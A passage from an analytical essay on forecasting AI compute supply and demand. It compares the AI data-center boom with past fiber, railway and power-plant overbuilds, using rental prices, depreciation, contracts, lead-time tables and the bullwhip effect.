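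The quoted figures aren't tied to a price, so they don't measure quantity demanded in the strict sense. They may reflect what AI and cloud companies plan to install, and those companies could cut their plans if rents rose or their own customers left. Adding the two shortfalls to get 23 gigawatts could also count the same project twice, since a company that can't get a data center in 2027 will probably still want one in 2028.

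The supply figure is ambitious too, since all the world's AI chips needed only about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If data center builders fall behind, chips could pile up unused, and chip makers would then lose orders.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction, expects capacity to double in 2027, according to MacCarthy. This supply-side forecast stands even though Texas and New York have halted new AI data centers. Epoch AI found that chips do about 1.28 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, so twice the power would support about 2.6 times the computing. The forecast therefore implies that computing will keep growing at roughly the current pace for another year.

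S&P Global (2026) projects that annual revenue from AI infrastructure will rise from $101 billion in 2025 to $532 billion in 2030 for inference, and from $127 billion to $336 billion for training. Combined revenue would grow by an average of 31% a year, less than half the rate at which the cloud companies' spending is growing now.

MacCarthy himself thinks the shortage is temporary and that companies will build far more than customers need. A glut could follow the shortage, but nobody can score a forecast of one unless it gives a date and a size.

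### Which method has done best?

Among forecasts made more than a few months ahead, those based on supply have been the most accurate. Dean's forecast of the world's stock of compute at the end of 2025 was within about 10%, and chip production has stayed within Epoch AI's range, though that range is wide. Forecasts based on spending were mostly too low, from both chip sellers and sceptics. According to the AI Futures Project, forecasters surveyed about 2025 also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half.

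But a much simpler method would have matched Dean's. His table shows chip sales rising from 2 million H100-equivalents in 2023 to 5 million in 2024. Repeating that growth gives 12.5 million for 2025, while his detailed model gave 11 million and Epoch AI's estimates imply about 13 million. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the data, since most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have ranges of about 1.5-fold in either direction. So we can't tell from this record whether studying packaging lines and memory factories gives better forecasts than assuming last year's growth will repeat.

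The shortage also gave supply-side forecasts an advantage. When buyers want every chip that factories can make, sales equal production, so a forecaster can predict sales from production knowing only that demand is high enough. This method would fail in the first year that buyers wanted fewer chips than factories could make. Someone who forecast fiber sales from the capacity of Corning's plants would have done well until 2001, when Corning began to idle them.

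All the forecasts since 2023 cover a single boom, so their results are closer to one test than to nine independent ones. A single cause, such as the success of coding agents, could have pushed AI spending above what AMD, the analysts and the sceptics all expected. OpenAI's 2018 forecast is the only one in the table that covers a period when growth in what it measured nearly stopped. Chips were available, but few developers were ready to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training run, and within three years the forecast was about a hundred times too high.

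## Is AI compute different from fiber and power plants?

Nobody will know for years whether the AI boom will end as the fiber boom did, so people mostly argue about how similar the two are. MacCarthy thinks AI is repeating the pattern of railroads and fiber. He accepts that data centers are scarce today and that AI use is growing fast, but he calls the scarcity temporary. He thinks investors are paying for more data centers than customers can support, and that the resulting contraction will probably damage the whole economy.

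The research firm Gartner (2026) calculates that owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion, according to Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*. The comparison is harsh on the owners, because a data center that opens in 2030 will earn most of its revenue after that year. But suppose they spend about $7 trillion by 2030, as Gartner expects, on equipment that lasts five years. If the cost is spread over the equipment's life, roughly $4 trillion of it falls before the end of 2030, which is more than the expected revenue even before electricity costs.

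McKinsey's *Powering AI* (2026) concludes that an overbuild of data centers is unlikely. It notes that models keep improving, customers often sign up before construction, and the biggest builders are very profitable. *Hello, Claude?* (Tunguz, 2026) goes further and describes demand exceeding supply through 2028 because power, data centers and memory are all scarce.

### Busy chips and dark fiber

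By 2002 the telecom industry was using only 2.7% of the fiber it had laid in the preceding few years, according to Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?*. AI providers, in contrast, struggle to serve everyone at peak hours, according to Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, which uses figures from 2025 and treats this as a basic difference from telecom.

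The difference is real, but it concerns capacity that companies ordered a year or more ago, while the risk is in what they have ordered since. Internet providers were also short of capacity in 1997, four years before the glut was obvious. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) adds that shortages of memory, packaging and power can hide an overbuild by delaying the point when buyers have a choice and prices fall.

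That moment may have arrived in late 2026, though the evidence is only a few weeks old. In early September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Rents for chips already running had fallen too. If servers had gone unsold only because buyers had no buildings to put them in, those rents should have risen.

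Rental prices are a noisy measure. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That $0.79 gap is larger than the price rise that made news in September.

### How long the equipment lasts

Fiber can carry data for decades, while AI chips lose most of their value within several years. An AI glut should therefore end sooner, because the surplus chips wear out or become obsolete, but their owners lose money faster. A chip that could earn money for five years but has no customer for the first two loses 40% of its working life, and probably more than 40% of its value, because it would have earned the most in those years. Two years without a customer would use up 8% of the life of a cable that lasts 25 years.

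How long chips stay useful is disputed. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies were overestimating how long their chips would stay useful, which made their profits look higher. Rents for the H100, a chip released in 2022, were rising in September 2026, which is evidence against his claim. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* suggests that old chips might keep their value because they can run freely available models for $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. Ornn sells data on chip prices, and its figure assumes that the chips are always busy. In a glut, they would sometimes sit idle, and owners of newer chips would be cutting their prices too.

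Much of what companies are building for AI will last far longer than the chips, including the power plants. McKinsey's strongest argument is about these. Fiber could only carry data, but a power plant can serve anyone, so a utility that builds for AI can sell the electricity to other customers if AI disappoints. McKinsey also expects a shortage of generating capacity by 2030, in gigawatts:

New demand of 120 plus plant retirements of 50 to 75, minus 40 of spare capacity and 100 of committed new plants, leaves a shortfall of 30 to 55.

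The shortfall would disappear only if new demand were 25% to 46% below McKinsey's forecast. That would be a large error, but Georgia Power cut its expected data center growth by 45% within 18 months. McKinsey's forecast already discounts speculative requests, so it should be more accurate than Georgia Power's was.

The best counterexample to McKinsey's argument is the power plants built in the 1970s. They could also serve any customer, but utilities still built far too many because total demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. A general-purpose plant protects its owner only when other uses grow enough to replace the one that disappoints. Location also matters, since a plant in Louisiana does little for a shortage in Ohio, and a power line to an abandoned data center has few other uses. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) warns of a "12-figure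 overbuild" of data centers and power supply, meaning at least $100 billion. Lovins's 1976 scenario for energy use was one of the few that did not prove too high.

### Getting more from the same equipment

Fiber owners suffered because multiplexing let each strand they had already laid carry about 100 times as much data. Alderson argues that nothing similar is happening to AI chips. He estimates that yearly gains in work per watt have slowed from 69% to 44%, so next year's chip will not make this year's worthless.

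Multiplexing let telecom companies carry more data over existing fiber, and the closest equivalent in AI is better software, which gets more out of existing chips. The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen about 71% a year, mostly because of software. Lovins puts the yearly gain in efficiency at roughly fourfold. Alderson names a jump in efficiency as the biggest risk to his argument, though he had seen no sign of one. Chips have stayed busy so far because users move on to better models and longer tasks. Telecom customers also found new uses for bandwidth, but more slowly than capacity grew.

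*Jevons or DWDM?*, from the newsletter divergentcompute, bases a test on this comparison (DWDM is a form of multiplexing used in fiber networks). It accepts that cheaper tokens will increase use, but points out that companies must repay their debts in dollars however much use grows, and that Internet traffic grew throughout the telecom crash. The outcome therefore depends on what happens to revenue when prices fall. It finds mixed evidence in 2026. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown severalfold while prices fell, but orders placed in 2024 and 2025 are still arriving.

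The idea is right, but the newsletter's test is too strict. The test is whether a tenfold price cut raises revenue more than tenfold, which would require a price elasticity above 2. A price cut would raise revenue at any elasticity above 1, though perhaps by less than the builders need.

### Profits, debts and contracts

Fiber carriers such as Level 3 built their networks with borrowed money and had little other income. The big cloud companies pay for most of their data centers from profits. McKinsey notes that they raised capital spending by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2026 while maintaining strong margins, and Gartner agrees that they could sustain their AI investments for years.

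It doesn't say the same of neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that build AI data centers and rent them out. Gartner predicts that over 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius lost at least half their value in the month after October 6, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high. So part of the industry, though a smaller part, looks like telecom in 2000.

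A wealthy builder is less likely to go bankrupt, but its wealth doesn't create demand for what it builds. Wealth may even allow a larger overbuild, because a company with Alphabet's advertising income can keep building long after lenders would have cut off a weaker borrower.

McKinsey also finds contracts reassuring, since builders increasingly have a tenant before they start. Many fiber carriers built without one. But McKinsey's own figures weaken this point. Requests to connect large users to the grid total nine times the demand it expects from them by 2030. Projects that are under contract or very likely to go ahead within a year still total twice that demand. If McKinsey's forecast is right, half the demand from even these projects will be missing in 2030 because they are late, smaller than planned or never built. Contracts also depend on the customer's ability to pay. Eighty-eight utilities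 had signed contracts for Washington's nuclear plants 4 and 5, and the bondholders still lost their money.

### Building to keep up with rivals

Some companies buy compute mainly because a competitor is buying it. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two AI companies would each earn $10 billion a year if both built modestly. If only one builds heavily, it earns $15 billion and the other earns $3 billion. If both do, they earn $5 billion each. Each company earns more by building heavily whatever its rival does, so both build heavily and earn $5 billion instead of $10 billion.

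Alderson sees the same pressure. He expects rational companies to overbuild, because losing users by building too little is worse than wasting money by building too much. The eight fiber carriers also raced each other, so rivalry makes AI more like telecom. Rivalry also means orders can exceed customer demand for years, then fall quickly if one rival gives up.

MacCarthy and Klaus think the race is already pointless because existing models are good enough for almost all business uses. They cite a report that spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, had leveled off at about 11% of the revenue from its tools. But a constant share of fast-growing revenue is also growing fast, so this is weak evidence that customers don't need better models.

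Governments compete too, and they can tolerate idle capacity longer than companies can. In 2025, China's AI data centers were reportedly only 20% to 30% utilized. The country set up a national cloud service to sell the surplus, and local governments cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months. American companies were complaining of shortages at the same time, which suggests that one country can have a glut while another has a shortage when chips differ or customers can't easily move their work.

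### Ordering two years ahead

AI companies don't have to forecast as far ahead as utilities did, but they can still overbuild by more, because the size of the error also depends on growth rates. A data center takes two to three years to build and its chips take six to twelve months to arrive, according to Alderson, while a power plant in the 1970s could take ten years. A utility that expected demand to grow 7% a year and got 2.2% had built 58% too much after ten years. An AI company that expects demand to grow 2.5-fold a year and gets 1.8-fold will have built 93% too much after two.

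The table shows that second case, starting with demand and capacity equal at 100 units. Builders order capacity two years before it opens. In one version, they notice the slower growth at the end of year 1 and stop ordering. In the other, they never change their plans. Both versions assume that chips don't wear out and prices stay the same.

| Year | Demand | Capacity if orders stop after year 1 | Share in use | Capacity if orders never change | Share in use |
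|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 180 | 250 | 72% | 250 | 72% |
| 2 | 324 | 625 | 52% | 625 | 52% |
| 3 | 583 | 625 | 93% | 1,563 | 37% |

Builders who react at once still have almost half their capacity idle in year 2, because they had already ordered it. The glut then nearly disappears within a year. If a fifth of the chips wore out in year 3, capacity would fall to 500 units, and there would be a shortage again. Utilities in the early 1980s had a much smaller surplus, but they needed about five years of growth at 2.5% a year to absorb it. This fast recovery for AI compute depends on demand growing 80% a year throughout, and a real slump might slow it.

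Builders could also cut prices to put the idle chips to use. To sell all 625 units in year 2, they would have to charge 39% of the planned price if the elasticity of demand is 0.7, 52% if it is 1 and 65% if it is 1.5. Even at 1.5, their revenue would be about a third below plan.

UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data center capacity due in 2028 at risk. Delaying 30% of the capacity due to open in year 2 would have helped these builders by raising the share of the total in use from 52% to 63%.

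### Limits on building

The argument for ever more compute also assumes that companies can build it. So far, one shortage has followed another. Tunguz's *The AI Bullwhip* traces them from GPUs in 2023 to memory in 2024 and 2025, ordinary processors in late 2025, and hard disks in 2026. Tunguz reports that Western Digital and Seagate have sold all the high-capacity disks they can make this year, and that a data center now costs more than $20 billion per gigawatt.

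Local opposition is a newer limit. In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt new large data centers. According to *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026), the halt lasts up to a year and covers facilities that can draw at least 50 megawatts, unless officials had already accepted certain permit applications as complete. At the time, projects that together needed more than 12 gigawatts, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state. Fourteen state legislatures had introduced bills restricting data centers, but most limits in force were local, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

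These limits may block less capacity than the headlines suggest. MacCarthy cites a count of $260 billion in projects cancelled in 2026. At $20 billion to $32 billion per gigawatt, depending on whether the figure includes chips, that comes to between 8 and 13 gigawatts, or 3% to 5% of the 241 gigawatts that US developers had announced by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis argues that most of the projects behind reports of mass delays were speculative and never likely to open in 2026. Similarly, MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause, but some of that capacity would never have opened anyway.

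The analyst Paul Kedrosky has pointed out that if companies are planning to build too much, limits on construction could save them from part of the loss. In an example from MacCarthy and Klaus, the industry can support 100 new data centers but wants to build 1,000, and opposition might prevent some of the other 900. Limits reduce the loss only if companies respond by planning less.

Buyers often respond to a chip shortage by ordering more than they need. Suppose three companies need 100 chips each, but the manufacturer can make only 150 and divides them in proportion to orders. Each company gets 50. A company that orders 200 while the others still order 100 gets 75, so soon all three order 200. They still get 50 each, but the manufacturer now sees orders for 600 chips and starts building production lines to fill them. Once it can make 300, the companies have what they need and cancel the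 rest. Economists call this magnification of orders the bullwhip effect.

Requests for power work the same way. By McKinsey's count, AEP Ohio's minimum bills removed 81% of the requests it had received. In *The AI infrastructure paradox*, Forss (2026) describes the industry as over-ordering and under-building at the same time, and calls announced demand a poor guide for investors. Physical limits hold down construction for now, but they also lead buyers to place duplicate orders, which encourage suppliers to expand too much. When the limits ease, the shortage can turn into a glut.

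### Three meanings of a burst bubble

People who say that the AI bubble will burst may mean that investors will lose money, that capacity will sit idle, or that compute will stop growing. Earlier booms often ended in heavy losses without any lasting fall in use:

| Boom | Investors | Capacity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Got dividends of about 2.8% instead of the 10% they hoped for | Rival lines competed for the same passengers | By 1857 many lines earned more than the original forecasts |
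| US power plants, 1970s | Holders of $2.25 billion in Washington nuclear bonds faced default | Reserve margins rose from 21% to about 37% | Electricity sales were 54% higher in 1987 than in 1972 |
| Fiber, late 1990s | Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt | More than 90% of fiber was unused | Internet traffic kept growing through the crash |

Growth can also stop without a crash. The compute used in the largest AI training run hardly grew between 2018 and 2021, but no investors were ruined, because few had spent money expecting it to grow.

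AI investors have already taken large paper losses. MacCarthy and Klaus put the market losses of early November 2026 at about $3 trillion, and AI stocks fell sharply again later that month, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). MacCarthy and Klaus blame overinvestment, while others blame election results that made limits on data centers more likely. The first explanation implies that companies will have too much capacity, and the second that they won't be allowed to build enough.

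Chip purchases would have to fall very far for the world's stock of AI compute to stop growing. Suppose the stock is 800 units after a year in which companies bought 500, roughly the current proportions, and a fifth of it wears out each year. Companies would need to buy 160 units the next year just to replace what wore out, so purchases would have to fall 68% to stop growth. A 40% fall would badly hurt chip makers and their shareholders, but the stock would still grow by about 18% that year.
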